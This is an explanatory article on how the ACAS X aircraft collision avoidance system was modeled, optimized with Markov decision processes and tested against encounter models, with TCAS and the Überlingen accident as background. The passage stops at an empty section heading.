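# How the ACAS X aircraft collision avoidance system was modeled and verified

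## Airborne collision avoidance and the ACAS X family

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes dangerously close, instructs the pilot to climb, descend or, in some versions, turn. Large airliners have carried one, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), since the 1990s. The United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a family of systems called Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) to succeed it. Engineers wrote the TCAS logic by hand, as rules. For ACAS X, a computer calculated the advice by optimizing against a probabilistic model of aircraft and pilots, and stored the result as a large table of numbers.

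*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that collision avoidance is the last of several layers of protection. The first is airspace design, which puts eastbound aircraft at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. Air traffic controllers then give instructions to keep aircraft apart. The onboard collision avoidance system works independently of the controllers and is most active in the final minute before a possible collision. Its advice goes straight to the flight crew, and a controller usually learns of it only when the crew reports it.

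The aircraft that carries the system is the *ownship*, and the other aircraft is the *intruder*, which may have a system of its own. Collisions between jet transports are so rare (about one in 650 million flight hours, by the same review) that engineers measure safety by a more frequent event, the *near mid-air collision* (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision. The definition ignores the shapes of the aircraft, so a simulation can treat both as points.

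### What the system can ask of a pilot

TCAS gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") prompts the crew to look for the intruder and prepare to maneuver. A resolution advisory, usually just called an *advisory*, instructs them to change their vertical rate or keep it within limits. All TCAS advisories are vertical because the equipment measures an intruder's bearing too poorly to choose between a left and a right turn (Kuchar and Drumm, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, 2007). The vertical rates below come from the FAA booklet *Introduction to TCAS II* (2011).

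| Advisory | Vertical rate required |
|---|---|
| Do not climb / do not descend | No climb / no descent |
| Limit climb or descent | No more than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 ft/min |
| Level off | Zero |
| Climb / descend | 1,500 to 2,000 ft/min in that direction |
| Maintain climb / descent | The present rate, if between 1,500 and 4,400 ft/min |
| Increase climb / descent | 2,500 ft/min |

The direction of an advisory, up or down, is its *sense*. As an encounter develops, the system can strengthen an advisory, weaken it or reverse its sense. An advisory is *preventive* if the aircraft already complies and *corrective* if the pilot has to change vertical speed. Older versions of TCAS announced a corrective limit on vertical speed as "adjust vertical speed, adjust", and some pilots responded by climbing or descending faster. Version 7.1 announces "level off, level off" instead, even where a smaller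 change would be enough.

TCAS announces "clear of conflict" in the cockpit at the end of an encounter. In research on ACAS X, the phrase, shortened to COC, more broadly labels the system's output whenever it gives the pilot no instruction, including when no intruder is a threat.

### How TCAS chooses

A TCAS unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, typically once per second. The travel time of the reply gives the distance, and the reply itself carries the intruder's altitude. From successive replies the unit computes two times, both called *tau*:

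range tau (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

vertical tau (seconds) = 60 × altitude difference (feet) ÷ vertical closing speed (feet per minute)

An intruder 5 nautical miles away and closing at 720 knots has a range tau of 25 seconds. Both formulas extrapolate the present motion in a straight line, so they don't account for a turn or for a climbing aircraft that is about to level off.

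In the basic scheme, an advisory requires both taus to be below a threshold that rises with altitude: 15 seconds just above 1,000 feet, 25 seconds between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, and 35 seconds above 20,000 feet. Two aircraft that converge slowly can get very close while tau stays large, so the designers added fixed distances that let a close intruder meet the test whatever its closing speed. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, these distances are 0.55 nautical miles and 600 feet.

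TCAS next chooses the sense of the maneuver, up or down. It projects one climb and one descent for the ownship, assuming that the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet per minute. It assumes that the intruder continues in a straight line. TCAS normally chooses the sense that leaves more vertical separation at the closest point. If that maneuver would cross the intruder's altitude and the other would still leave enough separation (300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude), TCAS chooses the non-crossing maneuver.

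TCAS determines the strength of the advisory by making more projections of the same kind and selecting the mildest advisory that gives adequate separation. In an example from Kuchar and Drumm, the ownship is descending at 1,000 feet per minute and needs 400 feet of separation. Out of five candidates, TCAS selects a descent limit of 500 feet per minute. If the intruder were 100 feet higher, TCAS would select "don't descend", and if it were 200 feet higher, TCAS would select "climb".

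TCAS adds many special rules to this core. It gives no advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, and it withholds them when the intruder's track is too uncertain. Two equipped aircraft coordinate over a data link so that one goes up and the other down, and if both pick the same direction at the same time, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its choice. Katz and colleagues write that, in a system built this way, changing one rule or parameter can shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict, so even a small revision needs extensive analysis.

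TCAS nevertheless works well. In modeling studies, it reduced collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had the system, and about 62 when both had it and both crews responded to their advisories.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, one crew did not follow its TCAS advisory. A Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter, both equipped with TCAS, were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a study of the accident, gives the sequence to the second. At 21:34:49 the controller in Zurich, who was working alone and had only just noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS issued "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS called for a climb, the commander replied that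 the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. TCAS then strengthened both advisories without changing their directions, issuing "increase descent" to the Boeing at 21:35:10 and "increase climb" to the Tupolev at 21:35:24. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, and all 71 people on board died.

Why did TCAS not reverse the advisories? Had it done so, the Tupolev would have received the instruction that its crew was already carrying out. Kuchar and Drumm traced the answer to the rules of version 7, which permitted a reversal only under four conditions:

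- The aircraft with the lower transponder address had to initiate it.
- The projection of the current advisory had to show too little separation.
- The projection of the reversed advisory had to show enough.
- The aircraft had to be at least 100 feet apart vertically.

The Tupolev had the lower address, so its unit had to make the decision. To test the second condition, the unit projected the Tupolev's path as if it were following its "climb" advisory, although it was actually descending. The projected path cleared the Boeing with room to spare until the last few seconds. Giving the Boeing the lower address probably wouldn't have helped, because the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically and the fourth condition would have failed.

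Even the crew that followed its advisory did not respond like the pilot in the model. According to flight-recorder data in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), the Boeing took about 14 seconds after the advisory to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. The standard response would take about 8 seconds, with a 5-second delay followed by about 3 seconds of acceleration at 0.25 g. The crew reacted within about 2 seconds, faster than the model assumed, but pitched the aircraft down more gently.

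The accident had causes outside TCAS itself. The bureau lists two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory. The systemic causes it lists include contradictory rules on the use of TCAS and the practice of leaving a single controller on duty at night. The first advisories were sound, but the logic could not detect that its assumption about the pilot had become false. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, state that a reversal would have prevented the collision. Kuchar and Drumm write more cautiously that both crews would "presumably" have followed one, and that in many other encounters a reversal would make matters worse.

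Crews often depart from the standard response. Lincoln Laboratory, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology research center that had helped to develop TCAS, monitored the airspace around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006. Of the pilots who received a climb advisory, only 13 percent responded as promptly and as strongly as TCAS assumes. Another 63 percent went the right way but too slowly or too gently, and 24 percent went the wrong way. Some of those who went the wrong way had probably seen the intruder and judged the advisory unnecessary, but their reasons make little difference to the model. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, estimated that encounters with a missing reversal occurred more than fifty times a year in Europe and might cause a collision there every four years.

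Eurocontrol also proposed a fix in which the unit would compare the ownship's recent vertical motion with the advisory and, if the two disagreed, project from the observed motion. The fix would also remove the 100-foot condition. Version 7.1, whose standard dates from June 2008, permits additional reversals in such vertical chases.

### From TCAS to ACAS X

Kochenderfer and colleagues regarded that repair as a patch for one situation and argued that general robustness needed a different design. They were describing their own replacement for TCAS, so some caution is fair, but monitoring data support a second argument, unrelated to Überlingen, that TCAS alerts too often. In more than four years of records from the United States, 51 percent of advisories came from encounters in which pilots were deliberately keeping 500 feet of vertical separation by eye, a normal and safe procedure. The FAA's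 plans for satellite-based traffic management would bring aircraft even closer together.

Conceptual work on an optimized logic began at Lincoln Laboratory in 2008, according to *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (Castle, 2012). The FAA opened formal research in 2009, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (Castle, 2014). The FAA planned a first proof-of-concept flight test for 2013, and a chart in the 2014 overview lists "2013 Flight Test" among successive development versions of the logic. For that test, a TCAS manufacturer would install the new logic in an existing TCAS unit without changing the surveillance hardware, so that any difference in behavior would come from the logic.

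The X stands for a family, and its members differ in the aircraft they serve and in what they can advise:

- **ACAS Xa** is the replacement for TCAS on large crewed aircraft. The "a" refers to active surveillance, meaning that the unit interrogates other aircraft. It chooses from the same vertical advisories as TCAS. A companion mode, Xo, changes the alerting for selected procedures such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways.
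- **ACAS Xu** is for unmanned aircraft. Many of these cannot climb or descend as fast as an airliner, so Xu has gentler vertical advisories and adds turns, which it specifies in degrees per second.
- **ACAS sXu** is for small unmanned aircraft, for which researchers have also proposed a smaller NMAC volume.
- **ACAS Xr** is for helicopters and other rotorcraft.

Early plans also included Xp, a version for private aircraft that would only listen for the positions other aircraft broadcast.

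These versions are built by the same method but differ in most other ways. The vertical logic uses relative altitude, the two vertical rates and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The turning logic uses distance, bearing, relative heading and the two speeds. A result about one therefore does not automatically apply to the other. The names have also changed meaning over time, so a claim about "ACAS Xu" needs a date. Castle's 2014 table gives Xu "coordinated" vertical advisories and no turns, whereas Katz and colleagues describe a system that issues both.

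### Several models, several verifiers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that a safety guarantee for an AI system should have three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. In these terms, the TCAS unit in the Tupolev had a world model that allowed for only one kind of pilot. ACAS X is an instructive case because researchers examined it with several world models and verifiers. One world model is the set of random accelerations and delayed pilot responses against which the computer optimized the advisories. Another is a statistical model fitted to radar tracks, and a third consists of differential equations for continuous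 flight. The verifiers include probabilistic model checkers, theorem provers and programs that analyze neural networks. Each guarantee holds only within the world model used and covers only the object that researchers gave the verifier.

That object was often something other than the system in an airliner. It might be the score table (the stored output of the optimization), the discretized model used to compute that table, or a set of neural networks trained to imitate a table.

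| Kind of evidence | What it examined |
|---|---|
| Simulated encounters, replayed radar traffic, flight tests | Successive development versions of ACAS Xa: the score table together with the software around it |
| Probabilistic model checking | The discretized optimization model and the advisories computed from it |
| Machine-checked proofs about continuous motion | A hand-written model of two aircraft and an advisory, with no score table in it |
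| Comparison with the proved conditions | A development version of the Xa score table |
| Proofs about network outputs | Neural networks from an early Xu prototype |
| Verification of networks together with aircraft motion | The early Xu prototype networks, and open research imitations of ACAS X |

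## Computing the advisories from a probabilistic model

The designers of ACAS X modeled the many paths that two aircraft might take, assigned a penalty to every unwanted event, and had a computer find the advisory with the lowest expected penalty for each situation. In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) give the equations, grids and penalties of an early model they built for the FAA. Later versions of ACAS Xa use the same method with larger tables and more advisories.

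### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a situation in which someone has to act again and again without knowing exactly what each action will lead to. It has four ingredients:

- a set of states, where a state s describes the whole situation at one moment
- a set of actions, here the advisories and the option of giving none
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ one step later
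- costs C(s, a), the price of taking action a in state s

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so any history that matters must be part of the state. A pilot who heard "descend" three seconds ago will behave differently from one who has heard nothing. The state therefore includes the current advisory and the time left until the pilot reacts.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the lowest expected cost, meaning the total cost of the rest of the encounter averaged over everything that might happen. Nobody could list all the possible paths, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the encounter. *Dynamic programming*, a technique more than fifty years old, avoids the list by working backward from the end. Let Jₖ(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s with k steps left. At the end,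 J₀(s) is simply the cost of a collision if s is a collision, and zero otherwise. For each earlier step:

Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × Jₖ₋₁(s′)

Jₖ(s) = the smallest Jₖ(s, a) among the available actions

The first line adds the immediate cost of an action to the average future cost over all possible next states. The second line gives the action with the lowest total cost. Each round depends only on the results of the previous round.

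### A toy encounter

Suppose two aircraft will meet in two steps, and the altitude around the intruder is divided into cells. If the ownship ends in the intruder's cell, the aircraft collide, which carries a penalty of 1. Each step with an advisory adds a penalty of 0.1. Without an advisory, the ownship stays in its cell with probability 1/2 and drifts one cell up or down with probability 1/4 each. "Climb" moves it up one cell with probability 3/4 and otherwise has no effect. "Descend" works the same way downward.

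With one step left and the aircraft level with each other, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.5, the probability that they stay level and collide. Climbing has a cost of 0.1 plus a 0.25 chance of collision, or 0.35. With two steps left, climbing from the intruder's altitude again adds 0.1. The ownship then moves to the cell above (cost 0.10) with probability 3/4 or stays level with the intruder (cost 0.35) with probability 1/4, so the expected cost is 0.1 + 3/4 × 0.10 + 1/4 × 0.35 = 0.2625. The table gives all the costs at and above the intruder's altitude. Below it, the costs are the same with climb and descend swapped.

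| Steps left | Ownship's position | No advisory | Climb | Descend | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level with intruder | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Climb or descend |
| 1 | One cell above | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.85 | Climb |
| 1 | Two cells above | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No advisory |
| 2 | Level with intruder | 0.225 | 0.2625 | 0.2625 | No advisory |
| 2 | One cell above | 0.1375 | 0.125 | 0.3875 | Climb |
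| 2 | Two cells above | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.175 | No advisory |

With two steps left and the aircraft level, the optimal choice is to wait. Half the time the ownship drifts up or down by itself, and one advisory in the right direction then removes all the risk. But waiting leads to a collision 12.5 percent of the time, whereas climbing at once and continuing to climb would reduce that to 6.25 percent, the lowest risk any policy can achieve from that position. The optimal policy therefore doubles the risk to avoid one step of alerting. If the penalty for an advisory were 0.05 instead of 0.1, climbing at once would have the lower expected total penalty (0.1625 against 0.175).

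### The optimization model

In the first version of the real model, the intruder approaches head-on at a constant closing speed, and neither aircraft turns. The system makes one decision per second. Five variables describe the state, and the computation works on a grid of their values:

| Variable | Values on the grid | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship | −1,000 to 1,000 ft, every 100 ft | 21 |
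| Ownship's vertical rate | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min, every 250 ft/min | 21 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | the same | 21 |
| Time to closest horizontal approach (τ) | 0 to 40 s, every second | 41 |
| Current advisory and seconds until the pilot responds | discrete | 23 |

Multiplying these together gives 8.7 million grid points. The last variable has 23 values because it tracks both the advisory and the seconds until the pilot responds. The system can open with a climb or a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, and the pilot starts to follow exactly 5 seconds later, so each of these two advisories needs five countdown values. The system can then reverse, strengthen or weaken the advisory with one of four follow-up advisories, a climb or a descent at 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. The pilot follows these after 3 seconds, so each needs three values. Clear of conflict adds one more. This early version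 has no preventive advisories, such as "do not climb".

A pilot who is following an advisory accelerates at exactly 0.25 g, or 0.33 g for a follow-up advisory, until the vertical rate is in the required range. At all other times, each aircraft's vertical acceleration is random, following a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared, so an aircraft mostly flies straight but may wander. To shorten the sums, the computation replaces the bell curves with five sample pairs of random accelerations. In one pair neither aircraft accelerates, and in each of the others only one does. The intruder has no collision avoidance system and does not react to the ownship.

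The costs express what the designers want:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 |
| Alert | 0.01 |
| Reversal | 0.01 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

The negative cost is a small reward that leads the system to end an advisory once the danger is over. With an alert cost of 0.01, an alert is worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by about one percentage point or more, ignoring later costs. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", and for encounters in three dimensions they cut the alert cost to 0.001. The developers of ACAS X later tuned such costs using simulation results.

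One processor core computed the whole 263-megabyte table in less than a minute. Fifteen seconds into one simulated encounter, the costs were 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb, so the system issued "descend". The first two costs were so close that a slightly higher penalty for alerts could have changed the decision.

### What the optimum guarantees

Mathematically, no other policy has a lower expected cost from any grid point, for the chosen costs and number of seconds, if the aircraft moves between grid points with the model's probabilities. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) used a simpler cost, 1 for a conflict plus a fixed amount for an alert. With that cost, no policy can reach the same level of safety as the optimal policy with fewer alerts, provided that the model is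 correct.

Minimizing expected cost does not guarantee that the aircraft will not collide. Expected cost is an average, so a very improbable collision adds almost nothing to it, and the optimized advisories will not prevent that collision if doing so takes too many alerts. There are also collisions that no advisory can prevent. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude, already too close to maneuver.

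The guarantee also applies to motion on the grid, which only approximates continuous flight. Suppose the ownship climbs steadily at 1,500 feet per minute while the intruder flies level. The ownship rises 25 feet each second, but the grid has altitudes only every 100 feet. To keep the average right, the method splits the probability between the two nearest grid points, so each second the aircraft has a 3/4 chance of staying at the same altitude and a 1/4 chance of jumping 100 feet. After 20 seconds the average climb is correct at 500 feet, but the standard deviation is about 190 feet, even though the actual climb is steady. That is nearly twice the vertical separation that defines an NMAC. A finer grid reduces this false spread but requires a larger table. In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore describe the computed policy as only approximately optimal for continuous flight,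 with a quality that depends on the grid, the interpolation and the sampling.

The guarantee does not apply if real aircraft accelerate more or less than the model's, although designers can widen it somewhat. In *robust* dynamic programming, the computer uses several transition models and, at each step, assigns each action the highest cost that any of them predicts. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos did this with standard deviations of 4, 6 and 8 feet per second squared. They then simulated encounters from a statistical model fitted to radar data, in which aircraft move quite differently than in the three transition models. Compared with the best result from optimizing against a single model, the probability of an NMAC fell from 0.000875 to 0.000295, and the probability of an alert rose from 0.932 to 0.963. The formal guarantee, however, still covers only the three models of random acceleration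 used in the optimization.

### What the optimal advice reveals about the model

The table has 8.7 million entries, too many to read directly, so the designers plotted slices of it. Each plot has time to closest approach on one axis and relative altitude on the other, and its colors show the best advisory at each point. Some shapes in the plots look like mistakes.

When fewer than 5 seconds remain, the system issues no new advisory, even with the intruder dead ahead at the same altitude. The simplified model assumes that every pilot takes exactly 5 seconds to respond, so an advisory in the last 5 seconds cannot change the outcome but still adds a penalty of 0.01. Issuing no advisory is optimal under that assumption, but the assumption is unrealistic. Once the model includes some chance of a faster response, the alerts extend into those last seconds. According to the 2012 article by Kochenderfer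 and colleagues, the model behind ACAS X assigns probability to a wide variety of delays, so the gap in alerts comes from the simplified model and not from the operational design.

The alerting region also has a notch at its early edge, where the intruder is far away in time and almost exactly level with the ownship. There the system delays the alert, as in the toy encounter, until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has no such delay. If the ownship is already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute and the intruder is slightly above it, the best advisory can be to keep climbing through the intruder's altitude, because too little time remains to stop the climb and pass below.

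The pilot model deserves particular attention because the optimizer fits the advisories to it whether or not it is realistic. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried two probabilistic pilot models. In both, a pilot who has not yet responded to an initial advisory starts to follow it with probability 1/6 each second, which gives an average delay of 5 seconds. After ten chances to respond, about 16 percent of pilots have still not done so. For follow-up advisories the probability is 1/4, which gives an average delay of 3 seconds.

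The two models differ in what happens when a pilot does not respond to a new advisory. In the smaller model, with 13 advisory states, the pilot also stops following the old advisory, while in the larger one, with 49, the pilot keeps following it. This difference changes the optimal advice. For example, when two aircraft are level and the pilot is responding to "descend", the system reverses to "climb" in a wider range of situations under the larger model, because the pilot may keep descending for a while and needs the extra time. It also sometimes strengthens the descent to 2,500 feet per minute. Under the smaller model it never does so in the same set of states, because a new instruction has a 3/4 chance of making the pilot stop descending.

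Neither model includes a pilot who maneuvers against the advisory, as the Tupolev's crew did over Überlingen. The system can partly compensate for this in flight. Each second, it compares the ownship's measured vertical rate with the rates expected from a responding and a non-responding pilot, and updates the probability of each. If the pilot appears not to be responding, the costs shift and a reversal may become the lowest-cost choice, without a special rule for vertical chases. However, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that this estimate may become unstable when a pilot does something the model does not account for.

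### Splitting the problem in two

Real aircraft turn, and most pass each other at a safe horizontal distance. Adding the horizontal variables to the grid would have produced a table of more than a terabyte. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoided this by observing that vertical advisories control only vertical motion. If the advisories don't affect horizontal motion, that motion matters only because it determines when the aircraft will be close, so they computed two tables.

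The vertical table contains the expected cost Jₖ(v, a) of each advisory a in vertical state v, assuming the intruder will come within 500 feet horizontally in exactly k seconds. The table has one layer for each k from 0 to 39 and another for an intruder that doesn't get that close within the horizon. In this version, τ now means the time until horizontal separation drops below 500 feet, rather than the time to closest approach.

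The timing table has three variables: the horizontal distance, the relative speed, and the angle between the relative velocity and the line joining the aircraft. On a grid of about 730,000 points, with random horizontal accelerations, a similar backward recursion gives Dₖ(u), the probability that an intruder in horizontal state u will first come within 500 feet in k seconds. In flight, the system combines the two:

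cost of advisory a = Σ Dₖ(u) × Jₖ(v, a)

The sum runs over all values of k, including "not within the horizon". Together the tables take up about 500 megabytes.

The probabilities also help to distinguish threats from intruders that will pass without a conflict. In one simulated encounter, dividing distance by closing speed, much as TCAS does, gave a τ of about 22 seconds, but the timing table gave a roughly 40 percent chance that the intruder would not come within 500 feet in the next 40 seconds. Over a million simulated encounters, the optimized logic alerted 540,113 times with the timing table and 939,745 times with the simple division. There were two NMACs with the table and one with the division.

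The split assumes that advisories leave horizontal motion unchanged, which is false when a pilot turns while climbing. The formula also introduces a subtler error. Each Jₖ is the cost of acting optimally when exactly k seconds are known to remain, so averaging these costs assumes that the exact time will become known right after the present decision. The average therefore somewhat underestimates the future cost, and the combined policy is only approximately optimal, even within the model.

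The recursion also stops when the intruder comes within 500 feet. This works for head-on encounters, which are over in a second or so, but two aircraft on nearly parallel tracks can stay that close for much longer. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos fixed this by adding five rounds of the recursion at τ = 0, which let the system issue advisories at close range.

Jeannin and colleagues examined a 2015 development version of ACAS Xa called run 13. Its score table also combined two sub-tables, one with 698,819 points and one with 38,053,125. The system looks them up in succession, which allows about 27 trillion combinations. For the turning advisories of ACAS Xu, the designers swapped the roles of the vertical and horizontal directions. Katz and colleagues describe the horizontal variables as the controlled part and τ as the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

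### From the table to an advisory

Once per second, the system estimates where the aircraft are, looks up the costs and selects the cheapest advisory. The estimate is necessarily rough. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos modeled a TCAS-like sensor with a standard error of 50 feet in distance and 10 degrees in bearing, and with altitude reports in steps of 25 feet. At a distance of 5 nautical miles, an error of 10 degrees puts the intruder more than 5,000 feet to one side of its true position. A tracking program combines the successive measurements into a *belief*, a list of possible states with a probability b(s) for each. The system then chooses the advisory with the lowest average cost:

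chosen advisory = the a with the smallest Σ b(s) × J(s, a)

The toy encounter shows why this is better than acting on the most likely state. Suppose the ownship, with one step left, has a 55 percent chance of being two cells above the intruder and a 45 percent chance of being one cell above. In the more likely position, no advisory is needed. But the average cost of giving none is 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.1125, compared with 0.10 for a climb, so the system advises a climb.

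An MDP whose state is uncertain is called a *partially observable* MDP, and solving one exactly is usually infeasible. The averaging rule, known as QMDP, is an approximation that accounts for present uncertainty but assumes all uncertainty will vanish one second later. It tends to fail when some actions are worth taking for the information they provide. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected it to do well here because the choice of advisory hardly affects what the sensors can measure. Their argument is sensible, but it doesn't bound the error. As a further simplification, they used single best estimates for the intruder's altitude and vertical rate.

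The estimated states rarely coincide with grid points, which later documents call cut-points, so the system interpolates between the stored costs. For example, the cost at an altitude difference of 230 feet is 70 percent of the cost at 200 feet plus 30 percent of the cost at 300 feet. In several dimensions this becomes *multilinear* interpolation, a weighted average over all the corners of the surrounding grid cell. The system interpolates costs rather than advisories because "climb" and "descend" cannot be averaged.

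Interpolation can blur the boundary between an NMAC and a miss. In the head-on model, an NMAC means less than 100 feet of vertical separation at τ = 0, and the only grid altitude that meets this condition is zero. A separation of 50 feet is therefore an NMAC, but its interpolated cost is only 0.5, and at 90 feet the cost is 0.1. The optimality proof covers only the grid points.

### Costs that the optimization never saw

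The system may still adjust the costs before it selects an advisory. These adjustments, known as online costs or *online scores*, account for factors that the MDP leaves out, such as terrain. The state contains the altitude difference between the aircraft but not the height above terrain, so ACAS X adds a cost that discourages descents near the ground. Making height a sixth state variable would have let the optimizer plan around the terrain, but it would also have multiplied the size of the table.

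ACAS X also coordinates aircraft through online scores, and it keeps the TCAS order of priority. The aircraft that chooses first sends the other a message such as "do not climb", and the receiving system adds a large penalty to every climb advisory. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared this arrangement with a joint policy optimized for both aircraft. With noisy sensors and no messages, the joint policy led to an NMAC in 0.0165 percent of simulated encounters, because both systems sometimes estimated that their own aircraft was the higher one. The ordinary policy, which was optimized as if the intruder would never cooperate, reduced this to 0.0007 percent when combined with the messages.

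Turns are harder to coordinate because two aircraft should turn in the same direction when they meet head-on, such as both to the right, but in opposite directions when one is overtaking the other. Katz and colleagues report that ACAS Xu takes its horizontal coordination messages from a separate table, computed from an MDP whose actions are the messages.

Several intruders at once would make the MDP unmanageable. Each additional aircraft needs at least two more variables, and with them at least a hundred times more memory. ACAS X instead looks up the costs for each intruder as if the others were absent, notes the highest cost of each advisory and chooses the advisory for which this figure is lowest. In an encounter simulated by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, the second intruder was already moving away:

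| Advisory | Cost for intruder 1 | Cost for intruder 2 | Higher of the two | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 0.00595 | 0.001 | 0.00595 | 0.00695 |
| Climb | 0.00741 | 0.001 | 0.00741 | 0.00841 |
| None | 0.00601 | 0 | 0.00601 | 0.00601 |

The rule selects "descend". Adding the costs would have led the system to wait, because the sum counts the cost of the same alert twice. However, the rule can steer the ownship between two intruders. Katz and colleagues also show a case with intruders at equal distances to the left and right, where both turns look equally bad and the system advises neither.

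All of these adjustments conflict with an assumption behind the stored costs. The cost of "climb" in the table includes the expected cost of everything afterward, on the assumption that from the next second on the system can choose the best advisory against this one intruder. The assumption fails if the other aircraft has forbidden climbs, if the ground rules out a later descent or if a second intruder blocks the way. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledge this problem for coordination and expect the loss to be small. They may well be right, but simulation is needed to check, because the adjusted policy is not the solution of any MDP that the designers solved.

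## Testing by simulated encounters, recorded traffic and flight

The developers of ACAS X tested the complete advisory logic, including the online costs and the coordination between aircraft, in millions of simulated encounters. In each simulated second, the logic receives sensor measurements and may issue an advisory, a simulated pilot responds, and both aircraft move. The results depend on which encounters are simulated, so the developers needed a realistic set.

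### Fitting an encounter model to radar data

NMACs are too rare for engineers to rely on replaying real encounters, so they fit a statistical model, called an *encounter model*, to the encounters they have and generate new ones from it. MITRE, an American research organization, built one for TCAS in 1984 from the data of 12 radar sites, but it covered only vertical motion. A later international model covered three dimensions but allowed each aircraft only one maneuver in each. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) described a replacement based on 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites.

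The technical details are in a companion report by Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*. The recordings cover nine months and about 21 million flight hours by aircraft in contact with air traffic control. A program searched them for pairs of aircraft that met a looser version of the TCAS threat test. It discarded formation flights, parallel runway approaches and likely military exercises, because the pilots meant to fly close together.

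Sixteen variables describe each encounter, including the altitude layer, the speeds, turn rates and vertical rates of both aircraft, and the distances at which they pass. Many of these are related; an aircraft that climbs steeply, for example, seldom turns sharply. A single table with a probability for every combination of values would need far more data than the radars could provide. A *Bayesian network* avoids this by giving each variable its own small table of probabilities, which depend on only a few other variables. The probabilities for the horizontal passing distance depend only on the altitude layer and the vertical passing distance. The researchers divided each variable into bins, counted how often each combination occurred and converted the counts into probabilities. A search algorithm chose which variables to connect by scoring how well different networks matched the data.

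A second network gives the probabilities of the next second's turn and vertical rates from the present ones, so an aircraft can maneuver many times. To generate an encounter, a program takes four steps:

1. It draws the altitude layer, then the airspace class given that layer, and so on through the first network.
2. It draws new turn and vertical rates every second from the second network, usually from 40 seconds before the closest approach until 10 seconds after it.
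3. It simulates the path of each aircraft separately.
4. It shifts and rotates the two paths so that, without any avoidance, the aircraft pass each other at the distance and angle drawn in step 1.

To check the model, Kochenderfer and colleagues compared 10,000 generated encounters with the radar data on two features that the model has no variable for. The aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.46 percent of the real encounters and 11.42 percent of the generated ones. They started close together in 0.34 percent of the real encounters and 0.56 percent of the generated ones. The researchers considered the generated encounters realistic, and for most purposes they probably are. But both differences are more than three times what chance would typically produce in 10,000 samples, so they reflect small errors in the model. The model generates about 60 percent too many encounters that start at close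 range, where TCAS is known to be less effective.

The recordings also include maneuvers that pilots made in response to TCAS, which the researchers could not remove because they didn't know which aircraft had TCAS. They expected the resulting bias to be small. The recordings contain few unmanned aircraft, if any, and the program left out encounters below 1,000 feet above the ground. Other encounter models cover lower altitudes. According to *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021), a radar-based model of aircraft that fly independently of each other starts at 500 feet, and helicopter models based on the positions that aircraft broadcast start at 50 feet.

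### From encounters to a risk ratio

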